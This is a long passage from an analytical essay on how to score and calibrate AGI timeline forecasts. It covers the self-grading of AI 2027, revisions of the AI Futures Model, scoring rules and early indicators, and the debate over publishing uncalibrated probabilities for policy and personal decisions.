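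In August 2026 they graded the story again and put the pace at 70% to 90%. They had also changed the list of predictions, so the two figures do not show that AI sped up by that much. They removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including a predicted score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, where the best actual score had been 74.5%. They also removed the predictions about computing power for late 2025 and split the speed-up of research into separate figures for public and internal AI. Removing expired predictions makes sense for estimating the current pace, but a record of accuracy has to include them.

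The largest miss in August was public awareness of AI, which had barely moved in the poll the forecasters used. They wondered whether they should have chosen a different measure. One reader replied that the poll was more trustworthy than their impression that people were talking about AI more, since they spend their time with people who talk about it. Another suggestion was to leave the item out because public awareness does not affect how fast AI improves, which would have raised the pace they calculated. Each of these arguments has some merit, but it is easier to find reasons to excuse a prediction after it has failed, and the forecasters were grading their own predictions. They published their grades and reasoning, so others can redo the calculation.

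Some events in the story did not happen. In it, by mid-2026, the Chinese government is merging the country's AI companies, and the leading American company is secure against sophisticated criminals. The authors marked both as misses. They had also expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but by early 2026 they thought the gap was two months at most.

None of this measures calibration. The 75% pace comes from comparing actual events with a single scenario, and the authors never gave a probability for each prediction in it. If it was an 80th percentile fast scenario, as Astral Codex Ten suggested at the launch, the authors should have expected a pace below 100%. To test their calibration, they would have needed to publish a range for each quantity, such as revenue at the end of 2025.

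The end of 2026 will provide a much sharper test. In the typical model run at the story's pace, AI would have an 80% time horizon of about 120 hours, or three working weeks, by then. The median expert on the LEAP panel expected 3.4 hours. In May, Mythos Preview had a time horizon of 3.1 hours, more than five doublings short of 120.

### How the forecasters' own dates have moved

The AI Futures Project has traced Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for AGI back for several years:

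| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | |
| November 2020 | 2030 | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The oldest entries are rough. In 2018, Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance by 2040 but no median, so the project used that estimate to guess a median of 2070. The November 2020 figure is for a "point of no return", which is not necessarily the same as AGI.

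None of these median dates has arrived, so the forecasts can't be scored yet, but they show how stable Kokotajlo's views have been. Between December 2022 and January 2026, his median date for AGI moved more than three years later, so his forecast put AGI between four and five years away at the start and about five years away at the end. That resembles the old predictions, which always put AI 15 to 25 years away, although three years is a short time to judge by, and the pattern ended later in 2026, when his dates moved earlier again.

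In July 2022, Lifland revised his long-term forecast in response to a short-term forecasting error. He moved his median from 2060 to 2050 because he and other forecasters had, he wrote, "badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU", two of the benchmarks that the tournament participants underestimated that year.

### Whether short-range skill carries over

The 2022 tournament was partly an attempt to find out whether people who forecast well over one or two years also forecast well over twenty. If they do, their long-range views would deserve extra weight. Participants had estimated the risk of catastrophes by 2100, and the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between those estimates and accuracy on the 38 resolved questions. The most accurate quarter of participants did not tend to give higher or lower risk estimates than the rest.

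Similarly, in the AI Digest's survey for 2025, people who expected machines to outperform humans at everything by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Epoch AI points out that someone can expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still have long timelines, because they think benchmarks are a poor measure of AI's ability to do real work. Near-term questions about benchmarks therefore can't settle the disagreement over timelines.

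These results show that accurate forecasters disagree with one another about the long run, but they do not rule out that accurate forecasters are better than others at predicting it. The tournament's participants were also close in accuracy, and with 38 questions, much of the difference between individuals would be luck, so even a real link between accuracy and long-range views would be hard to detect.

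Testing the link between short-range and long-range accuracy requires waiting for the long-range outcomes. Philip Tetlock and colleagues did this in a 2023 study, using probabilities they had collected in 1988 and 1997 for events up to 25 years ahead, such as countries acquiring nuclear weapons or borders changing. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, and accuracy fell faster over longer periods on the subjects where specialists had no short-range advantage. This is some evidence that short-range skill carries over within a subject. But the researchers deliberately chose things that rarely change, for which "no change" is usually a good forecast, whereas it would have been a very bad forecast for AI since 2022.

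In a 2019 review for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser concluded that the older evidence was too poor to show how accurate forecasts of ten years or more usually are. Many of the forecasts that researchers had checked were vague, and few included probabilities.

There is far more evidence for short horizons. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms, with horizons from hours to years. The forecast probabilities generally matched how often events happened in 12 subject areas, but were systematically biased in some of the most consequential ones. Crowds can therefore be well calibrated on the kinds of questions that platforms ask and resolve in large numbers, but questions about when AGI will arrive are not among them.

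The tournament's next questions come due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The answers will make it possible for the first time to compare accuracy over three years with accuracy over eight, but most of the dates Kokotajlo has given since 2020 will already have passed.

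## What it would take to calibrate an AI timeline model

The Automated Coder milestone can occur only once, so calibrating a timeline model means checking its other predictions, such as coding uplift, time horizons and revenue in six months. The model's makers would have to publish those forecasts in a form that others can score.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by the American research organisation RAND, describes how far the field is from calibration. No forecast of AGI has come due, so nobody has a track record on it. Outsiders have not systematically tried to reproduce the influential models or find their coding errors. Forecasts can also influence what they predict. Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of the report. The researchers who directed and checked the drafts found invented references and overstated claims,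 so its details are worth checking against the original sources. Its overall assessment is easy to confirm. For example, the best-documented outside check so far, titotal's critique of the *AI 2027* model, was a physicist's own initiative. It helped move the model's median by more than two years.

A timeline model would need to meet these requirements:

| Requirement | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
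| A frozen, dated version of the model | The modellers correct a forecast late and count it as a success |
| Full distributions, not medians | Nobody can tell whether the stated uncertainty was too narrow |
| Milestones that an outsider can resolve | The modellers decide whether their own forecast came true |
| Many intermediate quantities, forecast at several horizons | One lucky or unlucky outcome settles the verdict |
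| Hindcasts free of later knowledge | The model looks accurate about a past its makers already knew |
| A simple baseline to beat | The model gets credit for a trend that anyone could have extended |
| Scoring by people other than the authors | The authors find excuses for their misses |

The AI Futures Model already provides full distributions. The other requirements are harder for it to meet.

### Which version to score

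The AI Futures Project revised its model repeatedly in 2026, and its authors' median dates for Automated Coder moved each time:

| Version | Basis | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, before April 2026 | Time horizon | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Newer METR data, faster doubling, and a lower threshold for Kokotajlo | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Coding uplift and revenue as well as time horizon | November 2027 | January 2030 |

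Some of these changes were based on measurements and others on impressions. According to Kokotajlo and colleagues, Kokotajlo cut the 80% time horizon he thought Automated Coder would need from three years to one in April because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a constant doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by log₂(3) × 4, or about six months. No measurement could have shown which threshold was right.

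The AI Futures Project replaced each version in less than five months, before a six-month forecast could come due. Continuing to score old versions would solve this problem. The project keeps dated copies of its authors' forecasts online, which helps, but a full archive would also need the code. In August the project replaced an approximation that would have made Automated Coder seem too close, so April's inputs would presumably give a different date in the new code.

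Pooling the scores of all versions would measure how well the team forecasts, but not whether the current model is calibrated, because most of the record would come from models the team had abandoned. The model and its authors also need separate scores. In January, Lifland's own median for Automated Coder was a year and a half later than the model's. The August model, run with Kokotajlo's inputs and before any manual adjustment, gave a less than 4% chance of the acceleration that METR's estimate implied in November.

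After that surprise, Lifland and colleagues kept the model but discarded every run that did not match METR's estimate. They fitted the filtered model to reproduce the acceleration, so only later measurements can test it. METR's estimate can still test the August version, which did badly on it.

### Who decides whether it happened

No company is likely to have to choose between its human software engineers and its coding AI, so an outsider would have to trust a company's answer to a hypothetical question to know whether Automated Coder had arrived.

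Even a definition more concrete than Automated Coder's can leave room for dispute. Under Anthropic's safety policy, AI has dramatically accelerated progress once capabilities improve, or the company expects them to improve, at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic wrote in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in its investigation, concluded from METR's report in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed it. If informed people disagree about whether a company has passed a written threshold, they will disagree even more about Automated Coder.

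Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction, but had to state it more precisely to make it falsifiable. It also asks for intermediate predictions, which would have let people check Anthropic's view before 2027.

A simply worded forecast can still be hard to score. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits a forecast from January that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer the forecaster had decided the forecast was clearly wrong, then found on closer inspection that it was more ambiguous.

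A forecast of a number must specify how that number will be measured. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's time horizon with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizon is 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If the horizon doubles every four months, a factor of 33 corresponds to about 20 months of progress, so a forecast that is right on one measure could be almost two years off on the other.

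Naam's comparison uses extrapolated values, which may exaggerate the gap. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that METR's tasks and typical tasks inside AI companies differ by only a factor of two or three. But it finds that the time horizon at 50% reliability is about 20 times longer on software tasks whose results are cheap and easy to check than on METR's tasks. The author had expected a factor of about four. A question about "the time horizon of the best AI" therefore has several answers, depending on the tasks, and the forecaster has to choose which tasks to use before seeing the results.

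AI companies can also influence the tests used to measure AI progress. RAND notes that OpenAI funded the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems did not know this. Meta entered a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 model in a public ranking. A good forecasting question therefore specifies who runs the test, which version of the AI is tested, and what happens if the test is withdrawn.

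### When slow progress has two explanations

Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasters had not settled whether their dates accounted for governments slowing AI down. The project's documentation implied that they did, but some of the forecasters had assumed they did not. They then decided to forecast what will happen if development goes "as fast as is technically feasible".

Kokotajlo's August forecast gave Automated Coder a 90% chance of arriving by April 2030 if development ran at full speed. If it has not arrived by then, a critic could call the forecast wrong, and a defender could reply that development did not run at full speed. Taken literally, the condition is never met, because every AI company uses some of its chips to serve customers and spends some time on safety tests. The November forecast assumed only "no substantial deliberate slowdown", which is easier to judge,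 but people could still argue about what counts as substantial.

The model's inputs can help show whether a forecast missed because the model was wrong or because its condition, that nobody deliberately slows AI down, failed. If computing power and research staff grow as the model assumes, and nobody restricts their use, but coding uplift falls behind, the model is wrong. If a treaty stops the largest training runs, the condition has failed. A loss of investor confidence is harder to classify, because companies would buy fewer chips without anyone intending to slow AI down. That should count against the model, because the path of computing power was a modeling choice.

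The authors could settle such cases in advance. For example, they could rule that the condition fails if a government or a leading AI company halts its largest training runs for more than three months, and ask someone outside the project to decide whether that has happened.

Even with a clear rule, the forecasts that people can score will come disproportionately from futures in which progress was slow, because governments are more likely to slow AI down when it is advancing fast. Imagine 100 equally likely futures. In 50 of them AI is on course to reach the milestone by 2030, and in the other 50 it is not. A model that ignores government action would correctly give the milestone a 50% chance. Suppose governments intervene in 30 of the fast futures and in none of the slow ones. People can score the forecast only in the remaining 70 futures, and AI reaches the milestone in 20 of those, or 29%.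 The model then looks badly overconfident, even though it was right about the technology.

Forecasting the slowdown as well avoids this. Halstead gave a 60% chance of Automated Coder by January 2030 at full speed. If Halstead also thought that there was a 25% chance of a deliberate slowdown, and that Automated Coder would then have a 20% chance of arriving in time, the overall forecast would be

0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%

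which people could score whatever governments do. The authors chose not to forecast the likelihood of a slowdown because they thought a conditional forecast was more informative. It probably is for a government deciding whether to intervene, but publishing both would cost little.

The forecast itself may affect whether the condition holds. RAND gives the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip keeps doubling. Chipmakers adopted it as a timetable, and Gordon Moore later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A forecast that AI will soon do its own research could speed up development by attracting investors, or slow it down by alarming governments. In their November update, Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If they succeed, nobody will be able to score their conditional forecast.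 They could avoid influencing the outcome by keeping a forecast sealed until its date, but then they couldn't use it to warn anyone.

### Hindcasts, baselines and outside scorers

Farmer and Lafond could run thousands of hindcasts because they had long cost records for 53 technologies. AI has a much shorter history, and it is hard to keep later knowledge out of hindcasts based on it. METR introduced its time-horizon measure in March 2025 and worked out values for older AI systems afterwards, so nobody in 2023 could have extended that trend. METR's later version of the data shows faster growth than the first, so a valid hindcast has to use the version that existed on the date it forecasts from.

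Later knowledge can also enter a hindcast through the choice of equations. The AI Futures Project added coding uplift to its model after a year in which coding tools became far more useful. A hindcast of the three-parameter uplift model would have almost no data to use, because the model's growth rate comes from two staff surveys.

A complicated model should also beat a simple one. In November, Lifland and colleagues published several simple extrapolations alongside the full model. These are some of their median dates for an AI that can replace a company's human researchers:

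| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Full model, filtered to match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in AI's skill at choosing and learning from experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the share of research tasks that AI does at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The full model includes the effect of AI speeding up its own development, which these simpler methods leave out. If such an AI arrives in February, including that effect will have improved the forecast, but if it arrives in September, a straight line will have been more accurate. Either result would be only one outcome, so comparing the methods every few months on quantities they all predict would be more informative.

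Outside scorers matter because forecasters who grade their own predictions also decide which ones to count, as the AI Futures Project did with *AI 2027*. RAND recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the companies whose futures they predict. But independence makes it harder to get the best evidence, which is inside those companies. METR obtained some of that evidence for its report on Anthropic, but readers cannot check the parts that Anthropic redacted.

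Regular scoring may also improve the forecasts. RAND describes an experiment by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who tracked forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. Machine-learning researchers were better calibrated in the second year, but a group of superforecasters kept underestimating progress.

### A small test of the uplift model

RAND proposes tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months ahead. The uplift model is simple enough to show how such a tournament might work. Kokotajlo's August medians were an uplift (U) of 2, with U − 1 doubling every five months. They imply an uplift of 3.3 in February 2027, 6.3 in August 2027 and 13.1 in February 2028. None of these dates has passed, so outsiders could still score the August version fairly, even though Kokotajlo would probably choose other inputs now.

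On each date, an outside organisation would collect these quantities and compare them with distributions registered in advance:

| Quantity | Source | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Coding uplift in a randomised trial | Independent evaluator | The level of uplift |
| Coding uplift reported by staff | Survey with the same question and the same way of choosing people each time | The doubling time |
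| 80% time horizon | A named version of METR's tasks | The time-horizon method |
| Yearly revenue rate of the leading AI company | Company accounts | The revenue method |
| Computing power of the leading AI company | Independent estimate | Whether the inputs grew as assumed |

The survey and the trial make up for each other's weaknesses. If two surveys exaggerate U − 1 by the same proportion, the exaggeration doesn't affect the growth rate calculated from them. Survey readings of U at 3.3 in February and 6.3 in August put U − 1 at 2.3 and then 5.3, which is 1.2 doublings in six months, or one every five months.

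Only the trial can show whether the uplift estimates are too high. METR's trial gave wide ranges, but it takes less precision to tell an uplift of 6 from one of 2 than to tell 1.2 from 1.04. But METR already had trouble finding developers who would work without AI, and finding them will get harder as AI becomes more useful. The trial would also need to include staff at AI companies, since the model is about them.

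To see how the scoring works, take the imaginary forecaster with three equally likely present uplifts and three equally likely doubling times. For August 2027, the nine combinations range from an uplift of 1.7 to one of 33, with a median of 6.3. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) can compare this distribution with two single-number forecasts. Measuring the penalty in doublings of U − 1 keeps very high uplifts from dominating it:

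| Forecast for August 2027 | Penalty if uplift is 4 | Penalty if uplift is 6.3 | Penalty if uplift is 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine combinations | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| The median alone, 6.3 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| No change from 2 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 4.2 |

A penalty of 1 means the forecast missed by one doubling, or about five months of progress. The median alone scores best only if the outcome is close to it. The "no change" forecast is an easy baseline to beat. A harder baseline would extend the growth between the last two surveys, and the model would have to beat it before anyone concluded that the model's extra assumptions helped.

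Forecasting five quantities on three dates gives each forecaster 15 scores. Because AI outcomes tend to move together, these might provide only about as much information as four independent scores. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster has an 18% chance of seeing at least two out of four independent outcomes fall outside their 80% ranges. The test could therefore expose a gross error within 18 months, but establishing good calibration would take many more rounds.

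Registering separate forecasts for the parts of a model could also show which part had failed. When METR's estimate surprised the AI Futures Project, Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause but could not reach a strong conclusion. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thought the speed-up might come from greater coding uplift than expected, from AI being better at research, or from something else. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argued that more computing power for experiments was a likely driver. Forecasts for each of these, registered in August, would have narrowed down the explanations.

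The scores would be weaker evidence about the date of Automated Coder. Suppose uplift reaches 6.3 in August 2027 and keeps doubling on schedule. Automated Coder then arrives in May 2028 if the threshold is 20, but in May 2029 if it is 100. Forecasters with these two thresholds would score identically on every quantity in the test.

The test may also be too slow. If Automated Coder arrives in November 2027, Kokotajlo's August median, forecasters will have had only two of the three readings by then. RAND similarly admits that most of its own research proposals would not matter on the shortest timelines.

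### Substitutes for the outcome

When a question has no answer yet, forecasters can be scored against one another. In reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, skilled forecasters in one group try to predict another group's median forecast. If they expect the other group to work hard at finding the truth, their best strategy is to do the same. This gives them a reason to think carefully about a distant question, and it can expose careless answers and idiosyncratic views.

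Rewarding forecasters for predicting another group's median cannot expose an error that both groups share. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Someone who privately thought the chance was 50% would have scored better against the superforecasters' median by reporting 2%. That report would have had almost no squared error, while 50% would have had an error of (0.50 − 0.023)², or 0.23, even though it was closer to the outcome. Shared errors are a particular danger for AI timelines because, as RAND points out, forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives.

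A single forecaster's answers are enough to check logical consistency. The probability of Automated Coder by 2028 cannot be higher than the probability by 2030, and a forecaster's conditional and overall probabilities should be mathematically compatible. Answers should also agree when the same question is asked in two forms, so a forecaster who gives a 50% chance by 2040 should name 2040 when asked for the year with a 50% chance. AI researchers often fail such tests because their dates shift with the framing of the question.

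Revisions can be checked too. Forecasters who can predict the direction of their next revision should make it now. Kokotajlo's dates moved later throughout 2025 and earlier in April, August and November 2026. This pattern is weak evidence of slow adjustment, because three unrelated revisions all go in the same direction a quarter of the time.

The size of the revisions is also limited. If a consistent forecaster starts with probability p, the squared changes up to the final answer should add up to p(1 − p) on average, or 0.25 for someone who starts at 50%. Moving from 50% to 80% and back twice already adds up to 4 × 0.3² = 0.36, with the question still open. One such record could be bad luck, but many would show that the forecaster overreacts to news. Passing all these checks would still not show that the forecasts were accurate, because consistent beliefs can be wrong.

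Forecasters can also tie the final question to an early indicator. Suppose a forecaster gives Automated Coder a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. They also give a 40% chance that measured coding uplift will exceed 8 by August 2027, and say they will raise their Automated Coder forecast to 80% if it does and lower it to 30% if it does not. These numbers are consistent, because 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 30% = 50%. In August 2027, people can score the 40% forecast and check whether the forecaster makes the promised revision. Two forecasters who disagree about the date can use the same method to find an early indicator they also disagree about.

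RAND suggests some indicators that should make planners reconsider longer timelines, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research. But an indicator helps only if it is connected to the final question, and people often dispute that connection. Tadepalli accepts that METR's report is evidence about the automation of AI research, but not that it shows how soon superintelligence will follow. People with long timelines often expect a shortage of data in other fields to hold AI back even after it can do AI research.

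The early indicator cannot test the 80% and 30% forecasts either. If uplift exceeds 8 and the forecaster moves to 80% as promised, we still won't know whether companies with that much uplift usually reach Automated Coder within 16 months. No company has ever reached it, and until one does, its link to the measurable quantities remains an assumption.

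## Whether uncalibrated probabilities should be published

Nobody can calibrate a forecast of Automated Coder before it arrives, but governments, companies and individuals are making plans now. Lifland defended publishing untested forecasts in an online exchange with a critic of the April 2025 model. His argument had four steps:

1. It is important to forecast when AGI will arrive.
2. A forecast that includes all the important factors has to use intuitive estimates for several parameters.
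3. Making the attempt and publishing it still improves public understanding, and shows the forecaster's reasoning better than a vague justification without a model.
4. It is therefore good to make and publish such models.

### Testing the case for publication

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive matter for some decisions, but a rough probability is often enough. Suppose a project takes five years to pay off and is worthless if AGI arrives first. A 10% chance of AGI within five years leaves the project with 90% of its expected value, and a 20% chance leaves it with 80%. Few people would change their plans over that difference, but a 70% chance would make most such projects not worth starting.

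Forecasters almost certainly need judgement, even if they only extend METR's trend, but that judgement can still be bad. Lifland pointed out that intelligence analysts and superforecasters also rely on intuitive estimates. However, they often find out within months whether they were right, and nobody gets that feedback on AGI forecasts.

Another participant in the discussion argued that intuition without feedback can support only a range of probabilities, which *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) calls interval probabilities. A forecaster might say that the chance of AGI by 2030 is between 20% and 60%, and decline to name a median. This argument objects only to false precision, so the forecaster could still publish the range.

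Good evidence supports the claim about transparency. titotal could find the mistakes in the April 2025 model because its authors had published the code, and could have found none of them from a headline probability alone. But most readers can't check code. One critic feared that people would see pages of calculations, assume that serious experts must be right, and be convinced by something they couldn't evaluate. Lifland had the same worry about other people's models.

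The critic Lifland was addressing did not object to publication, but wanted the authors to present the model as a modelling exercise, state the assumptions that drove the result first, and show how much the result depended on them. Lifland agreed that more rigour would have been better, but thought it would have taken much longer and led to similar conclusions about how plausible AGI by 2027 was. Later corrections nearly halved the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. This was still a serious possibility, but the change was large for anyone whose plans depended on the number.

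### Meaning without a track record

Some people object that a probability for a one-off event means nothing. Anyone can check a 40% chance of drawing a white ball from an urn by drawing many balls, but nobody can rerun this century to count how often AI destroys humanity.

Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, answers this objection in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. Everyone understands the statement that people probably won't land on Mars before 2050, and a percentage is a more exact statement of the same kind. A space agency might act differently if the chance were 5% instead of 25%, although both are "unlikely".

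In the Bayesian view, a probability expresses how strongly someone believes something, given what they know. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* recommends comparing the probability with that of a familiar event, such as a dice roll. A forecaster who gives AGI by 2030 a one in six chance considers it as likely as rolling a six. Other people can understand that belief even if the forecaster has no track record, but they need the track record to decide whether to agree.

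A percentage also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Alexander notes that the chance of heads is 50% both for a fair coin and for one biased in an unknown direction. After ten heads in a row, someone who knows the coin is fair should still say 50%, while someone who initially considered every possible bias equally likely should say 11/12, or 92%. Forecasters can therefore show how firmly they hold a probability by saying what would change it.

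Numbers also make it easier to find mistakes. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, imagines a sceptic who puts the risk of human extinction from AI at one in a million. The sceptic also sees a 1% chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack will shut down the American power grid for a day, and would raise their estimate of the extinction risk to one in a thousand if that happened. Together, these two figures imply an extinction risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's original estimate. If the sceptic had called both events "very unlikely", nobody could have noticed the contradiction.

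The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a similar reason for using numbers in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at more than 10%. Carlsmith thinks numbers are better than phrases such as "significant risk" at conveying his best guesses and helping people disagree productively. He multiplies the probabilities of several premises and warns that the number of premises may affect the result. Someone who never gives a premise more than 90% can reach at most 73% with three premises and 53% with six. Readers can spot this problem if the author publishes the probability of each premise.

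### Unreliable estimates and coercive policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor largely agree that one-off events can have probabilities. Their objection, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, is that nobody has good grounds for any particular estimate of the risk that AI will cause human extinction. They consider three ways in which a forecaster could persuade a sceptic:

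- **Past cases.** Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Nothing similar enough to extinction by AI has happened.
- **A tested theory.** Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. No comparable theory covers technological progress and politics.
- **Demonstrated skill.** A forecaster with a good record on elections has not shown any skill at predicting extinction.

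The estimates also vary widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and a quarter of the experts put it at 12% or more. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that there is still no standard method for making such estimates, and that people mean different things by "doom".

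Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record could hide a tendency to overestimate rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never gives a forecast below 1%. Reliably identifying the better forecaster would take about 100 million forecasts with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score, so they conclude that nobody could detect the exaggeration.

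Those numbers are so large partly because the two imaginary forecasters answer different questions, so luck affects their scores much more than the small difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough, or about 1,000 if every event had a true probability below 1%. Counting how many of the events happen can also reveal exaggerated probabilities in principle. If 300 unrelated events each have a 1% chance, there is only a 5% chance that none of them will happen. However, nobody can find 300 unrelated events that resemble extinction by AI, so the lack of past cases remains a serious problem.

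They also suspect that the logarithmic score encourages uncertain forecasters to give high answers. Someone who considers risks of 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10% equally plausible maximizes their expected score by reporting the average, 2.8%, which is higher than three of the four values. But 2.8% is also the right number for them to use in a decision, because it is the overall chance implied by their beliefs.

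A probability can be useful even when data are missing. The philosopher Huw Price, in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching it. Like people assessing AI risk, the engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on. Price argues that because doing nothing is also a choice, people managing risks often have to use imprecise and contested judgements.

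Hickman, who was working for Metaculus, makes the same point about nuclear war, for which there are also very few past cases. Hickman cites the site's forecast of a Russian invasion of Ukraine, which rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, while news outlets contradicted one another. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is one success, chosen afterwards, and forecasters had many earlier invasions to learn from. The example shows that a crowd can forecast a disputed event usefully, but it gives little support to estimates of extinction risk.

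Even a fairly reliable estimate might not justify coercion. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that banned companies from releasing AI models openly would have to explain the ban to the people it disadvantaged, and a forecaster's estimate of 10% would be a poor explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor accept extinction forecasts as academic work and as a possible help to private decision-makers, and they do not ask forecasters to stop publishing.

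Their principle leaves out the people whom AI development puts at risk, who could just as reasonably object to a danger they never accepted. The disagreement is then about the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor put it on those who want restrictions, while Price's argument implies that inaction needs a justification too. A reader of their essay added that uncertainty about extinction risk also makes it hard to know whether restricting AI development would increase that risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor predict it probably would. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and the reader wanted those policies to work if the risk was high as well.

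This critique applies less strongly to timelines. Narayanan and Kapoor favour forecasts of AI milestones, provided that the milestones matter in practice and people can tell whether they have been reached. Forecasts of revenue or of how much AI speeds up workers could meet both conditions. The Automated Coder milestone matters in practice, but outsiders may be unable to tell when it has been reached.

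### Basing life decisions on a toy model

titotal was worried about individuals more than governments. Some people had made major life decisions because of *AI 2027*, and titotal thought its model far too weak for that. In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, titotal allows modellers to pick one narrow slice of the possibilities "as long as you're very clear" about doing so. titotal's advice was to make plans that can survive extreme uncertainty about AI, and to avoid any that would go badly wrong if the forecast did.

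Defenders of the forecast replied that everyone makes decisions using some model, even a flawed one, and that intuition is also a model, but with hidden assumptions. For example, a person who keeps the same job and pension plan is acting as if AI will not soon disrupt either.

That is true, but it doesn't show that a written model is better than intuition. A published model has an authority that intuition lacks, so it can do more damage when it is wrong. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published a paper linking high public debt to slow growth, and politicians used it to argue for spending cuts. A spreadsheet error had left five of the 20 countries out of a key average. Someone who has to rely on untested models can reduce this danger by using several, including some in which AI progress stalls.

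The advice to make robust plans is also incomplete. Learning a broadly useful skill makes sense whether AGI arrives in three years or thirty. But someone choosing between campaigning for legislation this year and training for a decade for a senior government job cannot prepare equally well for both futures, so the choice depends on how likely each future is.

### Planning for a range of dates

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND paper, takes a middle position and recommends that governments treat forecasts as "scenario-structuring tools, not point estimates to optimize around". Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, and RAND wants governments to prepare for early AGI in the same way. RAND considers trends in computing power and investment more robust signals than predictions of a specific year.

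In practice, this means starting with measures that are useful on any timeline, such as hiring technical experts, building the capacity to test AI systems and creating forums for international coordination. RAND separates these from measures that make sense only on some timelines. Governments that impose strict safety rules in the near term are assuming that powerful AI is close, while those that wait to see what happens to jobs are assuming that it is not. RAND wants governments to state such assumptions openly and to decide in advance what evidence would make them reconsider.

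This advice keeps planners from relying on a date that no one can defend, but it gives them no guidance on how much to spend. A government with enough money for one of two programmes has to compare how likely each is to be needed. Planners need a rough probability even to choose scenarios, because RAND tells them to focus on those that are "plausible" as well as consequential.

RAND also discusses the argument that governments should assume short timelines because being unprepared would do more harm than preparing too early. It replies that premature rules do harm that is easy to overlook, such as preventing some research and setting requirements that small companies cannot afford to meet. How the harms of acting too early and too late compare depends partly on how likely short timelines are.

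### When the odds change the decision

Suppose an action costs 1 and would certainly prevent a loss of 20. It is worthwhile if the probability of the loss is more than 1/20, or 5%.

| Estimated chance of the loss | Expected loss prevented | Net benefit of acting |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| 10% | 2 | +1 |
| 40% | 8 | +7 |

People who estimate the probability at 10% and 40% should both act, even though their estimates differ by a factor of four. Someone who estimates 2% should not act, although that is only eight percentage points below 10%. If the action cost 4, the threshold would be 20%, and only the person at 40% should act. A planner who works out the threshold first may find that a crude estimate is enough.

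Similarly, an interval probability of 10% to 40% settles the decision, but one of 2% to 10% does not. Someone who thinks 2% and 10% are equally likely to be right can average them to 6% and should act, with an expected gain of 0.2. If research could first show which estimate was right, they would act only at 10%, and their expected gain would rise to 0.5. They should be willing to pay up to the difference, 0.3, for that research, which is 30% of the cost of acting.

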